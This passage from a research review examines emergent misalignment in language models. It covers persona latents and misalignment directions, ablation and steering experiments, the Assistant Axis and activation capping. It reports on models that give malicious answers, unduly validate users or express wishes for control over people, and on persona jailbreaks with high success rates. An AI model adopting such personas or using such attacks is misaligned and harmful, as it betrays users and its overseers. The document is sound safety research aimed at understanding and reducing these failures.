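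Latent #-1, which had fallen most, was also the best at restoring good behavior. It brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models while keeping incoherence below 1%, whereas every other re-aligning latent made answers less coherent. In ordinary conversations, it is most active on the marker that opens each assistant reply. Adding it makes answers clear, neutral and practical, and subtracting it makes them abstract and whimsical. Dupré la Tour calls it the "assistant persona" latent.

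The re-aligning latents could be the good end of the axis whose bad end is the toxic persona. If so, subtracting them from ordinary GPT-4o should make it misaligned. But subtracting many of the latents that were best at re-aligning models barely misaligned it, whereas the misaligned persona latents could both misalign the ordinary model and re-align misaligned ones.

Suppose that behavior depends only on a model's position along one line, with the ordinary GPT-4o at 0, a misaligned copy at 10, and malicious answers above 5. A latent that re-aligns the copy must move it at least 5 toward the good end. Subtracting that latent from the ordinary model should move it equally far in the other direction, to 5 or beyond, where misalignment begins. Most of the strongest re-aligning latents should therefore also strongly misalign the ordinary model when subtracted, but they did not.

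One axis could still produce this pattern if the threshold were much closer to the misaligned model. If the ordinary model were at 0, the misaligned model at 10 and the threshold at 8, a latent that shifts a model by 3 would re-align the misaligned model by moving it to 7, but would move the ordinary model only to 3. However, a latent with a larger effect should be better at both re-aligning and misaligning, so among the latents that fell, the best re-aligners should still be the best misaligners. That doesn't fit well with the weak misaligning effects of many of the best re-aligners.

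A simpler reading is that restoring the assistant and removing malice are different operations that both lead to good answers. On this reading, a model that has lost some of its assistant features may only become whimsical, and it needs something else, such as the toxic persona, to become malicious. Dupré la Tour likewise concludes that the two groups of latents have distinct causal roles. His list of re-aligners also includes latents for sad news, official announcements and formal documents. These seem to be sober kinds of writing rather than virtues, so the latents may work by displacing sarcasm or menace.

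The first reason for caution is that the re-aligning latents were chosen for their success in one direction, and latents chosen that way usually look weaker in a second test. This can't be the whole explanation, since Wang and colleagues also chose their ten for success in one direction and found that they worked in the other. The second reason is that the two interventions are not exact opposites. Adding the assistant latent to a misaligned model moves the activation back toward a normal value, whereas subtracting it from an ordinary model can push the activation to values that never occur in practice. The model may then become incoherent before it becomes malicious.

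### Four open-weight models

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or security. They then compared each one with a copy trained on good advice about the same subject, rather than with the original model, so that changes due to the subject cancel out.

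The features that rose included some for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play, and those that fell included some for refusal, empathy and the model's identity as an assistant. This resembles what happened in GPT-4o, although most of the features that changed were unrelated to alignment.

The team then picked 126 candidate features by hand, and 25 of them produced misalignment in the ordinary models. The most effective was a feature in Gemma 3 for a harmful jailbreak character. Adding it made the model give misaligned answers 62% of the time on Betley and colleagues' eight questions, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning the same model. The best features in the other three models reached 35%, 25% and 16%.

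Vetter and colleagues looked for features whose labels mentioned things like manipulation and toxicity, so the successful ones unsurprisingly look like bad characters. But the labels did help identify features that cause misalignment. In the three models for which the paper gives figures, features drawn at random from those that had risen most during training produced average misalignment of 0.2% or less, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the hand-picked ones. How much a feature had risen did not predict its effect.

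How strongly a feature misaligned an ordinary model also did not predict how well it could repair a misaligned one. The table compares the effect of adding each feature to an ordinary model with the best result from using it on a misaligned model.

| Feature | Misaligned answers when added to the ordinary model | Effect in misaligned models | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptive gender morality, Gemma 2 | 35% | Subtracting it did not reliably help | Vetter and colleagues |
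| Machiavellian strategist, Qwen2.5 | 16% | Subtracting it did not reliably help | Vetter and colleagues |
| Megalomaniacal declarations, Gemma 2 | Over 30% | Subtracting it left about 1% misaligned | Vetter and colleagues |
| Claims to be an assistant, Llama 3.1 | No figure | Adding it cut misalignment from 22.9% to 1.7% after bad medical advice | Vetter and colleagues |
| Toxic persona, GPT-4o | High | Subtracting it suppressed misalignment | Wang and colleagues |

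Vetter and colleagues suggest that subtracting a feature works best when the feature matches the mechanism that made the model misaligned. If so, several mechanisms can cause misalignment, and blocking one doesn't block the others. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 also produced different answers to the same question: a demand for worship, rules about how men and women should behave, and rhetoric about mobilizing the masses. Most of the successful features did share a theme, though, the pursuit of power and control.

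### One latent behind malice and validation

Better evidence for a common cause comes from a different way of choosing latents. The latents that change most in training need not be the ones that cause the behavior, so Dupré la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, tried to estimate each latent's causal contribution directly. They asked how much less likely an answer would become if the model's position along the latent were reset to its average. Since testing two million latents one by one would take too long, they used an approximation:

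δ = −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Here d is the latent's direction, a is the activation and ā is the average activation. The gradient g measures how a small change in the activation would change the model's loss on the answer, which is lower when the answer is more likely. The score δ is high when a latent is more active than usual and its activity makes the answer more likely. They computed δ for a bad and an acceptable answer to the same prompt, then ranked the latents by the difference.

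They applied this to two models, one that had become broadly misaligned after training on inaccurate health information and one that sometimes validated users' beliefs when it should not have, a form of sycophancy. The same latent ranked first in both. It was also the strongest at producing each fault in a model that had neither, raising misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

Malice and validation seem very different, so a shared cause is more striking here than it would be for threats and insults. But the latent may represent intensity rather than badness. It is most active on emotional political argument, the words most closely associated with it include "outrage" and "screaming", and Dupré la Tour and Mossing named it "provocative". An over-the-top model might threaten people when the topic is power and extravagantly praise a user's theory when the topic is the user. Researchers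 could separate the two readings by testing the latent on faults that need a calm tone, such as quiet deception or subtly wrong medical advice.

### Whether the data require personas

Wang and colleagues argue that broad misalignment arises when training on bad advice strengthens characters the model learned in pre-training. Marks and colleagues give a similar explanation, and they cite the toxic persona as support for their persona selection model.

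This explanation fits the improvement in prediction from latent #10 and the latent's stronger activation on jailbreaks that use a character. It also fits what reasoning models write before they answer. Wang and colleagues, in a paper at ICLR 2026, rewarded versions of o3-mini for wrong answers. In its reasoning, the original model often mentioned that it was answering as ChatGPT, while the retrained models more often mentioned another identity, such as a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT".

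The toxic persona result is weaker evidence that the latents existed before fine-tuning, because the autoencoder learned its dictionary from the pre-trained model and could only describe the effects of fine-tuning using features already in that dictionary. Marks and colleagues raise a similar worry that features reused from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the evidence look too favorable to their model.

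The results also fit a simpler account that does not require characters. Fine-tuning may strengthen whichever existing features make the bad answers more likely, whether they represent a villain, a sarcastic tone or a kind of document, and each feature would then have its own side effects. This would explain why the ten features include understatement and scathing reviews, and why different data produce different profiles. The persona account can also explain the profiles, but only by assuming several characters mixed in different proportions.

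In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf tried to separate the speaker from the content in Qwen2.5 14B. He had the model read the same response twice, once after describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once as carefully cautious. The response was identical both times, so the difference in activations came from the description. He did this in four fields and kept four dimensions for each. The overlap between fields averaged 0.51 on a scale where 1 means identical, while random directions would give 0.0008.

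Adding the shared directions to the ordinary model made up to 45% of judged answers misaligned. This is good evidence that a model's representation of who is speaking can cause broad misalignment, but weaker evidence that fine-tuning has to cause it that way. Removing the directions throughout training prevented misalignment, but it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behavior in the training data, which would be expected to prevent any broader misalignment that results from learning it.

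Nadaf also repeated the comparison between insecure code and the same code with an educational framing, which is among the best evidence for the persona account, but the result did not replicate in this model. After training on plain insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The first step of training pushed harder toward misaligned answers with the plain version, as the persona account predicts, but the difference was small and did not show up in what the model wrote. Because these rates are so low, the failure to replicate may reflect the weakness of the effect in this model more than its cause.

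Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the misaligning features and found many about villains, domination and manipulation. If speaking like a villain is evidence of being one, training on such text should misalign a model. To test this, they turned the documents into answers to suitable questions, keeping the human author's content and tone. Models trained on this data gave misaligned answers no more than 4.6% of the time, and the models with the highest rates were often incoherent. When a language model wrote new question-and-answer pairs inspired by the same documents, training on them produced misalignment of up to 10.4%, with incoherence below 10%. Pairs inspired by random documents had less effect.

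So the content matters, but it isn't enough. The persona account could still be right if training must link the villain persona to the assistant's role, and web text in an unfamiliar style does this badly. Alternatively, something about model-written text itself may be needed, which we would not have expected from the persona account.

Even if fine-tuning selects a character, the model may not play it consistently. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the persona selection model does not predict how coherent the new persona will be, or whether that persona will account for all of the model's behavior. In its *persona selection model*, Anthropic is confident that personas are an important part of how assistants behave, but less confident that they explain that behavior completely.

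In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) argue that harmful training also damages a model's general ability to represent characters. They had models answer moral questions in the roles of 100 different people. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings in 19% of its answers. This share rose to 73% after training on insecure code and 48% after training on secure code. Answers in the same role also became less repeatable, although secure code caused much of that loss too. General knowledge did not measurably decline.

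Costa and Vicente found that activations for different characters in Qwen3 235B varied along fewer effective directions after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. This suggests that the insecure-code training did more than replace the assistant with a darker character, since that alone should have left the model able to play other roles as before. The change could also make a model's dispositions look more one-dimensional than they were before harmful training, so an axis measured in misaligned models may be partly a product of that training.

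## Whether one misalignment direction recurs across differently trained models

If harmful fine-tuning pushes a model toward the bad end of a single axis, it should shift the activations in the same direction whether the training data is bad medical advice, risky investment tips or insecure code. To check this, researchers extract a misalignment direction from each fine-tuned model, usually as a difference in mean activations, and compute the cosine similarities between these directions.

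### Agreement among models trained on bad advice

The best-known claim that one misalignment direction recurs across differently trained models comes from *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), by Soligo, Turner and colleagues. As Li and colleagues describe it, models misaligned by different datasets gave very similar mean-difference directions, with cosines mostly above 0.8. According to Drake and Eberstadt, Soligo and colleagues also took a direction from one fine-tuned copy of Qwen2.5-14B, steered the ordinary model with it, and then ablated it from that copy and two others. All these models were versions of the same instruction-tuned Qwen model.

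Two later studies found similar agreement. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf compared three copies of Qwen2.5-14B trained on bad advice about medicine, finance and extreme sports. The agreement between their activation shifts measured 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random changes to the weights.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, separately on the same three kinds of advice and looked for shared components as well as shared directions. They ranked 368 attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, by how strongly each pushed the ordinary model toward the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three fine-tuned models. If the rankings were unrelated, the chance of even one such head would be below one in a thousand.

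These heads also affect behavior. Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of each model's top five heads with those of the same heads in the ordinary model. Misaligned answers fell from 38.9% to 22.9% in the medical model, from 50.7% to 12.5% in the financial model, and from 41.7% to 11.1% in the sports model. Replacing random heads in the same layers had little effect. However, the agreement between the rankings is probably somewhat inflated because all three directions came from the same 50 pairs of answers, written by the medical model.

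Both studies compared only models that were misaligned by training on bad advice. They show that bad advice on different subjects misaligns a model in much the same way, but they do not show that insecure code does too.

### Advice compared with code

Li and colleagues tested whether one misalignment direction recurs by extracting directions from copies of Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B trained on more varied data. In one dataset, the model professes unpopular tastes, such as liking recorder solos played out of tune. They also rewrote some conversations as code while keeping the content. For example, the question about the model's taste in music became a request for a function that returns a favorite kind of music, and the answer became a program that returns the same words as the original answer.

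| Model | Datasets compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 | +0.73 to +0.82 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to +0.02 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 | +0.09 to +0.37 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes | +0.80 | +0.74 to +0.86 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice as code | +0.46 | +0.36 to +0.63 |
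| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

The directions from the two kinds of advice agree about as well as Soligo and colleagues claimed. The 0.80 similarity between the directions for medical advice and unpopular tastes is more surprising, since such tastes, like enjoying bad recorder music, aren't dangerous. It is perhaps the best evidence in the table for a shared direction.

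But when the tastes are in code format, the cosine drops from 0.80 to −0.12. Medical advice in code format keeps a cosine of 0.46 with the original, so content still matters, but a direction that represented only how harmful the content is should have changed much less.

These cosines are raw, and 0.77 and 0.80 might shrink after whitening. Noise explains the low values better than the lack of whitening, which can't easily explain values near zero. The code versions caused less misalignment, and a direction estimated from few misaligned answers is imprecise. A model trained on code may also answer ordinary questions in code, in which case its "misalignment direction" could partly separate prose from programs.

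Li and colleagues then ablated two directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Without ablation, 4.48% of its answers to Betley and colleagues' eight questions were misaligned. Ablating the model's own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, while ablating the direction from the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%.

The drop is what we would expect if misaligned answers depend on a high position along the model's own direction. The rise is harder to explain. If û is the code direction and v̂ the medical direction, ablating û from an activation h changes its position along v̂ by

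−(h·û)(û·v̂)

Because the cosine is −0.04, ablating the code direction from an activation at position 10 along it moves that activation by only −10 × (−0.04) = 0.4 along the medical direction. So unless activations lie very far along the code direction, ablating it hardly moves the medical model along its own misalignment direction. The extra misalignment presumably has another source. For example, the code direction might represent a sober, technical manner that helps keep the medical model's answers harmless. General damage to the model is a less likely explanation because the misalignment rate counts only coherent answers, but the experiment didn't ablate a random direction for comparison.

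The starting rate was also only 4.48%, so ablating the model's own direction could not lower it by much. The rise of 10.8 percentage points is larger, but it comes from one model and one pair of datasets. One such case refutes the claim that every misaligned model shares a direction that can be ablated to make it safer, but it is little evidence of how often ablating the wrong direction would make a model worse.

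### Distance from the training data

Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads to prompts that the model already represented as similar to the training data. They measure the distance of a prompt as

d = 1 − cos(h, μ)

where h is the activation at the end of the prompt and μ is the average activation over the training prompts, both taken from the model before fine-tuning. They then fine-tuned six models on insecure code or on medical, financial or sports advice, in 12 combinations. An LLM judge scored the harmfulness of each model's answers to 822 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a public collection of conversations with chatbots.

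Prompts closer to the training data received more harmful answers in all 12 combinations. The average Spearman rank correlation was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning, so the nearby prompts were not already getting more harmful answers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports the related result that activations on the test prompts before fine-tuning could predict how aligned the answers would be afterwards.

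The figure of −0.73 makes the relationship look tighter than it is for individual prompts. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance and averaged the scores in groups of up to 20, which removes most of the variation between prompts. If the correlation across individual prompts is r and the relationship is roughly linear, the correlation across averages of 20 is about

R = r / √(r² + (1 − r²)/20)

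An r of only −0.23 gives an R of −0.73, so distance can predict the general trend well even though it predicts the answer to a particular prompt poorly.

Distance may also be a proxy for other properties of a prompt. For the three advice datasets, prompts closer to the training data also left the model more freedom in how to answer, and so more room to say something harmful. Insecure code did not show this pattern, but if the prompts closest to that dataset are requests for code, the model may just be writing insecure code, as it was trained to do.

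The judge is a smaller concern. Its scores correlated at 0.60 with the researchers' own scores for 200 answers, and about as strongly with scores from two other LLM judges. Random scoring errors would weaken the link with distance, so they can't have created it. They could matter more for the ablation result, which depends on how many answers fall on one side of a threshold.

Even if a prompt's distance from the training data strongly affected whether a model misbehaves, there could still be a single axis. Fine-tuning might move the model far along that axis when a prompt resembles the training data and only slightly when it doesn't. Distance would then predict which prompts lead to misbehavior, and the axis would explain what the different kinds of misbehavior have in common.

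The effect of distance is stronger evidence against the idea that the model has become an evil character in every conversation. Li and colleagues compared four models trained on insecure code with the same models before that training, which were either instructed to be evil or shown eight examples of evil answers. The correlations between distance and harmfulness were as follows.

| Model | Trained on insecure code | Told to be evil | Shown evil examples |
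|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

The trained models all follow the same pattern, and the prompted ones generally do not. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona, but the comparison supports a narrower conclusion. A model instructed to be evil receives the same instruction with every question, so there is little reason to expect its behavior to depend on how far the question is from a coding dataset. Fine-tuning could still strengthen a bad character that appears mainly in settings similar to the training data. Olmo is also an exception among the prompted models, because the evil instruction produced almost the same correlation as the training.

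Format also affects how much misalignment spreads. When Li and colleagues trained models on code and advice versions of the same content, the code version caused less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. This fits their account, because the eight test questions are conversational and so resemble advice more than code. It could also fit the persona account, because recommending a dangerous treatment to a patient reveals more about someone's character than writing a program that returns the same sentence, which might only be test data.

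Distance predicts harmfulness less well when the meaning of a question stays the same. Adding one or a few random tokens to the end of the eight questions spread the harmfulness scores over 50 to 75 points on a 100-point scale. Across three models and two kinds of rewording, the correlation between distance and harmfulness was never stronger than −0.23. A misalignment direction extracted with Soligo and colleagues' method predicted harmfulness better in some cases, with correlations from −0.06 to +0.69. The best predictor, with correlations from +0.33 to +0.75, was a direction that Li and colleagues fitted to the harmfulness scores. Their best account of these changes therefore also uses a single direction, although they had to fit a new one for each model and dataset.

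### Transplanting a direction in Qwen2.5

Li and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, so their results may not hold for misalignment that arises in reinforcement learning. They also updated all the weights of their models, whereas Haseeb and Tahir used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices.

In Drake and Eberstadt's case study of the Qwen2.5 family, 3.41% of Qwen2.5-32B's answers were misaligned after LoRA training on insecure code, compared with 0.34% after full fine-tuning on the same data. The cosine between the activation shift and the misalignment direction was +0.11 with LoRA and −0.10 with full fine-tuning. On a different set of texts, both cosines were negative, but the one for full fine-tuning was still lower. So the direction in which training moves a model can depend on the training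 method, even when the data is the same.

This could explain some of the difference between code and advice in Li and colleagues' results, since full fine-tuning on code may reach a different solution from LoRA. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because their fully fine-tuned code models also misbehaved, with an average harmfulness score of about 28 out of 100 on a larger set of Chatbot Arena prompts.

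Drake and Eberstadt also compared directions from four datasets after whitening:

| Datasets compared | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code and medical advice | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial advice | 0.12 |
| Insecure code and sports advice | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports advice | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports advice | 0.04 |
| Insecure code and financial advice | 0.03 |

All six values are higher than the value for an unrelated sentiment direction, but far below the agreement between repeated runs on the same data. Drake and Eberstadt conclude that the directions share a small component, to varying degrees, rather than one universal axis.

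The code and medical advice directions agree best here, which almost reverses the order Li and colleagues found. If format decided which directions agree, the three advice datasets should be closest to each other. The discrepancy between the studies could come from their different models, their different use of whitening, or the fact that Drake and Eberstadt took their code direction from a LoRA model. Both studies count against a universal direction, but they disagree about which datasets share a direction.

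Nadaf's results may reconcile them. In the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B, the reckless-speaker directions shared across his four fields captured 89% of the reckless-speaker directions for code and 94% of those for sports. A model may therefore represent reckless programmers and reckless advisers in much the same way, even if training on bad code doesn't always use that representation.

Drake and Eberstadt tested whether a direction from one model could misalign another. They took the direction from an instruction-tuned model misaligned by LoRA training on insecure code and added it to the raw pre-trained model, which had never been trained as an assistant. Of 2,000 answers, 3.55% were misaligned, compared with 0.90% for a random direction of equal length and 0.55% with no steering. Three repetitions with directions from other training runs averaged 2.83%, against about 1.1% for random directions.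 They left out a fourth run because it had produced only one misaligned answer, too few to estimate a direction.

The transplant also worked in reverse. Adding a direction from a misaligned pre-trained model to an instruction-tuned model that had learned to write secure code produced 67 misaligned answers out of 2,000, while a random direction produced one. The rates are low, but the direction can clearly cause misalignment across models with different later training.

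Unexpectedly, however, none of 800 answers were misaligned when Drake and Eberstadt added the direction from the insecure-code model to its parent, the ordinary instruction-tuned model. Their separately built trait vector did misalign the parent at the same strength. They suggest that the first direction may include parts specific to the fine-tuned model, which do not produce misalignment in the parent.

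### Blocking the direction during training

If misalignment depends on the direction, ablating the direction during training should prevent misalignment. Drake and Eberstadt ablated it throughout LoRA training on insecure code and switched the ablation off before testing. Across three runs, 0.8% to 1.6% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.4% to 6.0% when they ablated a random direction. The model still learned to write insecure code, which makes the result easier to interpret than the one from Nadaf's version of the experiment, where the model also failed to learn the narrow behavior.

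The result does not extend to every kind of intervention or data. Steering away from the direction during training on bad medical advice increased misalignment, from about 24% to 50% in the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Drake and Eberstadt think insecure code makes the misalignment direction a convenient shortcut that the model can do without. Bad medical advice is explicitly harmful, so the direction may be part of what the model has to learn, and the training compensates for the steering by pushing harder the other way. The two experiments also used different operations, and later training can offset the fixed shift that steering adds.

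They also failed to create misalignment by steering a model along the direction during training. They steered Qwen2.5-32B toward misalignment during full fine-tuning on insecure code, then removed the steering. Only 0.50% of its answers were misaligned, the same rate as after fine-tuning without steering. Adding the direction can change what a model says while the steering is active, but training with it left no lasting tendency to misbehave.

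### How much one direction accounts for

The table sorts these results by the four meanings of "accounts for": steering, ablation, prediction and variance explained. These studies report variance explained only as a share of the change caused by fine-tuning.

| Source | Misaligned answers when added | Effect of removal | Prediction | Share of the change from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soligo and colleagues | Induced in the ordinary model | Reduced, including in other fine-tuned copies | — | — |
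| Li and colleagues | — | Own direction: 4.48% to 1.30%. Code direction: 4.48% to 15.28% | Correlation of −0.06 to +0.69 with harmfulness after rewording | — |
| Drake and Eberstadt | 0.55% to 3.55% in the pre-trained model; 0% in the ordinary assistant | Own direction: 21.4% to 9.8%. Code direction: did not remove misalignment | — | About 1% to 3% of the activation shift |
| Nadaf, several directions together | 0% to 45.4% | 36% less misalignment | — | 0.3% of the weight change |
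| Haseeb and Tahir | 35–60% to 50–85% in models already misaligned | Replacing five heads: 41% to 75% less misalignment | — | — |

Ablating a model's own direction removed 71% of misaligned answers in Li and colleagues' finished models and 54% in Drake and Eberstadt's. These figures may understate how much the misalignment depends on the direction, because later layers can rebuild what an ablation removes. When Drake and Eberstadt ablated the direction at every layer, misalignment fell to 3.1%, but the answers also became less coherent. Ablating a direction taken from a model trained on different data is much less reliable. It worked for Soligo and colleagues, but the direction from the code-trained model failed to repair the medical model in Qwen and made it worse in Olmo.

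The shares in the last column are much smaller. The square of a cosine gives the share of a shift's squared length that lies along a direction. For LoRA training on insecure code, the cosines of 0.11 to 0.17 at two settings therefore correspond to shares of about 1% to 3%. Most of the change from fine-tuning lies in other directions, including whatever the model learned about writing code.

None of these figures measures how much of the variation in different bad traits the direction explains. The studies mostly score answers for general misalignment, often on the same eight questions. Domingues and colleagues found that models with similar scores can misbehave in very different ways, so ablating a direction could halve a model's score without changing its sycophancy or quiet deception.

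## The axis between the assistant and other characters

Researchers found the directions in the previous section by comparing answers they had already labeled as aligned or misaligned, so those directions were almost certain to relate to badness. A less biased test is to have a model play many characters, find the main way its activations differ between them, and then check whether the good characters are at one end and the bad ones at the other. Lu and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. In all three, the main difference was how closely the character resembled the default assistant.

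### Mapping 275 characters

Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 list 275 roles, from gamer and lawyer to oracle and hive, and write five system prompts telling a model to play each one. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each prompt, giving 1,200 answers per role. The team wanted questions that different characters would answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. An LLM judge separated the answers in which the model fully took on the character from those in which it played along but still called itself an AI. The team then averaged the middle-layer activations over each group of answers for each role, which produced 377 to 463 role vectors per model.

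Reaching 70% of the variance among these role vectors took 4 principal components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama. Since the first component is the largest, it must account for at least 70/4 = 17.5% of the variance in Gemma, 8.8% in Qwen and 3.7% in Llama. Its true share may be much larger, but it is below 70% in every model, so a good deal of the difference between characters lies in other components.

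That first component is much the same in all three models. The roles' positions along it correlate above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the third component, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma's component is nearly unrelated to either of theirs. The first is also the only one of the ten largest components on which the default assistant sits at an extreme. On a scale where the two outermost roles are at 0 and 1, the assistant is 0.03 from one end of the first component and 0.27 to 0.50 from the nearer end of the other nine.

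The first component does not have this meaning in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, the default assistant did not sit at either end. Lu and colleagues therefore define the Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = average default activation − average of the fully played role vectors

The direction between the default assistant and the other characters resembles the largest component, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of all three main models. Only the resemblance is a discovery, since such a direction exists in any model whose default differs at all from its characters.

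Which contrast is largest may also depend on the list of roles. If half the roles were saints and half were murderers, the difference between those two groups might well be the largest. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) rebuilt Qwen's Assistant Axis from a random selection of 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. The result had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the published axis, so the axis does not depend on a few particular roles. But a random sample has roughly the same mix of good and bad roles as the full list, and a list with more villains remains untested.

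The distinction seems to predate assistant training. Lu and colleagues gave Gemma's base model answers written by the assistant version, and the base model's first three components had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with the assistant version's. Because the base model was processing text it hadn't written, the result shows that it represents the characters in much the same way, but not that it would be more likely to produce any of them when generating text.

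### What lies at each end

The table gives some of the roles and traits closest to each end of the components that bear most on good and bad.

| Component | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|
| First, roles, Qwen | Evaluator, examiner, reviewer, consultant | Bohemian, wanderer, trickster, exile |
| First, roles, Llama | Interpreter, tutor, evaluator, reviewer | Ghost, hermit, wraith, bard |
| Third, roles, Qwen | Caregiver, counselor, empath, healer | Hacker, spy, saboteur, smuggler, robot |
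| First, traits, Qwen | Calm, serious, methodical, conscientious | Mercurial, edgy, irreverent, manic |
| First, traits, Llama | Diplomatic, supportive, conscientious, earnest | Flippant, impulsive, petty, bitter |
| Third, traits, Qwen | Benevolent, forgiving, empathetic | Cynical, callous, esoteric, erudite |

The far end of the first role component holds bards, ghosts and hermits, which are strange or theatrical but not wicked. The near end holds roles that involve reviewing documents. Qwen's third component is closer to good versus bad, with healers and caregivers at one end and saboteurs and smugglers at the other. But the robot is at the same end as the saboteurs, and Lu and colleagues tentatively label the contrast empathetic versus blunt. The default assistant is well inside both ends of this component, so if this is Qwen's moral axis, ordinary Qwen is not at the good end.

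Traits give the single-axis hypothesis somewhat more support. Lu and colleagues repeated the analysis with 240 traits, this time taking activations under prompts that encouraged a trait and subtracting those under prompts that discouraged it. The first component runs roughly from conscientious and calm to flippant and bitter. In Llama it comes close to a contrast between kind and unkind, but in Gemma the flippant end includes "goofy" and "whimsical". The component looks more like temperament than morality, since a patient, methodical fraudster would have many of the traits at the conscientious end. In Qwen, benevolence and callousness again appear on opposite sides of the third component, which also reflects how learned the speaker sounds.

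Still, the assistant end has some moral content. In Gemma and Llama, the roles least similar to the default assistant include the zealot, the narcissist, the fool and the hoarder. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models toward the assistant end and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". Steering made the models more likely to describe themselves as therapists or consultants and as friendly or kind, and less likely to claim a religious purpose. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a paper on persona vectors and what counts as an individual mind in a language model, takes this as a sign that the axis comes from pre-training.

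A study of a much smaller model found a similar split among characters that barely differ morally. In *Many Are My Names*, Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 3 4B reply as itself, reply as one of four characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), or write a story. They used sparse autoencoders to compare the features active in each setting. Some features separated the assistant from both role-play and stories, and the researchers call the state these features represent "Immersive Simulation Mode". Playing an ordinary janitor or a dog brings out this state, so it cannot be a mark of bad character.

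The same study also found that, at the three layers studied, the assistant shared 24 to 44 features with role-played characters but only 1 to 7 with story characters. A character the model plays still seems to be partly the assistant, with an immersive manner and some personal content added. This complicates the picture of a line with the assistant at one end and everyone else at the other.

### Steering along the axis

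Lu and colleagues tested whether the axis controls role-play by steering models in 50 roles near the assistant end, such as lawyer and debugger. A model told to take one of these roles usually keeps its identity as an AI. Qwen in the role of a debugger still gave its name as Qwen without steering, but it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience, when steered away from the assistant. Under steering, Llama took on human and nonhuman identities about equally often, while Gemma took on nonhuman ones more often.

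Stronger steering toward the far end of the Assistant Axis shifted both Llama and Gemma to mystical, poetic prose. When Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona latent to GPT-4o, its output expressed a wish for unlimited control over people. If the far end were the bad end, we would expect strong steering toward it to produce malice too.

The axis affects harmful behavior when a prompt supplies a harmful character. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 attacks in which the prompt assigns a character willing to help with a harmful request. The attacks succeeded 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, whereas the same kinds of questions without a character got harmful answers 0.5% to 4.5% of the time. Steering toward the assistant significantly lowered the success rate, mostly by making the models give harmless answers rather than refuse. Steering away raised it only slightly.

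The small effect of steering away could be a ceiling effect, since the attacks already worked so often. Yoo and colleagues started from a lower success rate, which left more room for an increase. Across nine languages, a persona attack on Qwen got clear and useful help with a harmful request 51.1% of the time. Steering toward the assistant lowered this to 22.9%, and steering away raised it to 57.7%. The steering toward the assistant was stronger than the steering away, which may explain some of the difference, though probably not all of it. A plausible explanation is that the axis governs how fully the model takes on a character, while the prompt determines which character that is. Steering further from the assistant would then add little once the prompt has set up a criminal character who is willing to help.

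### Activation capping

Constant steering also changes answers that were fine to begin with. Lu and colleagues therefore developed activation capping, which intervenes only when an activation has moved too far from the assistant:

h' = h − v̂ · min(h·v̂ − τ, 0)

Here v̂ is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. Suppose τ = 2. An activation at position −1 gives min(−3, 0) = −3, so the formula adds 3v̂ and raises the position to 2. An activation at position 4 gives min(2, 0) = 0 and does not change.

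The best results came from setting τ at the 25th percentile of positions in the role-play data, which is about where the average assistant response lies. Applying the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers or 16 of Llama's 80 reduced harmful responses to the attacks by nearly 60% without lowering scores for following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues picked these settings from many candidates using the same tests, so the benefit on new attacks is probably somewhat smaller.

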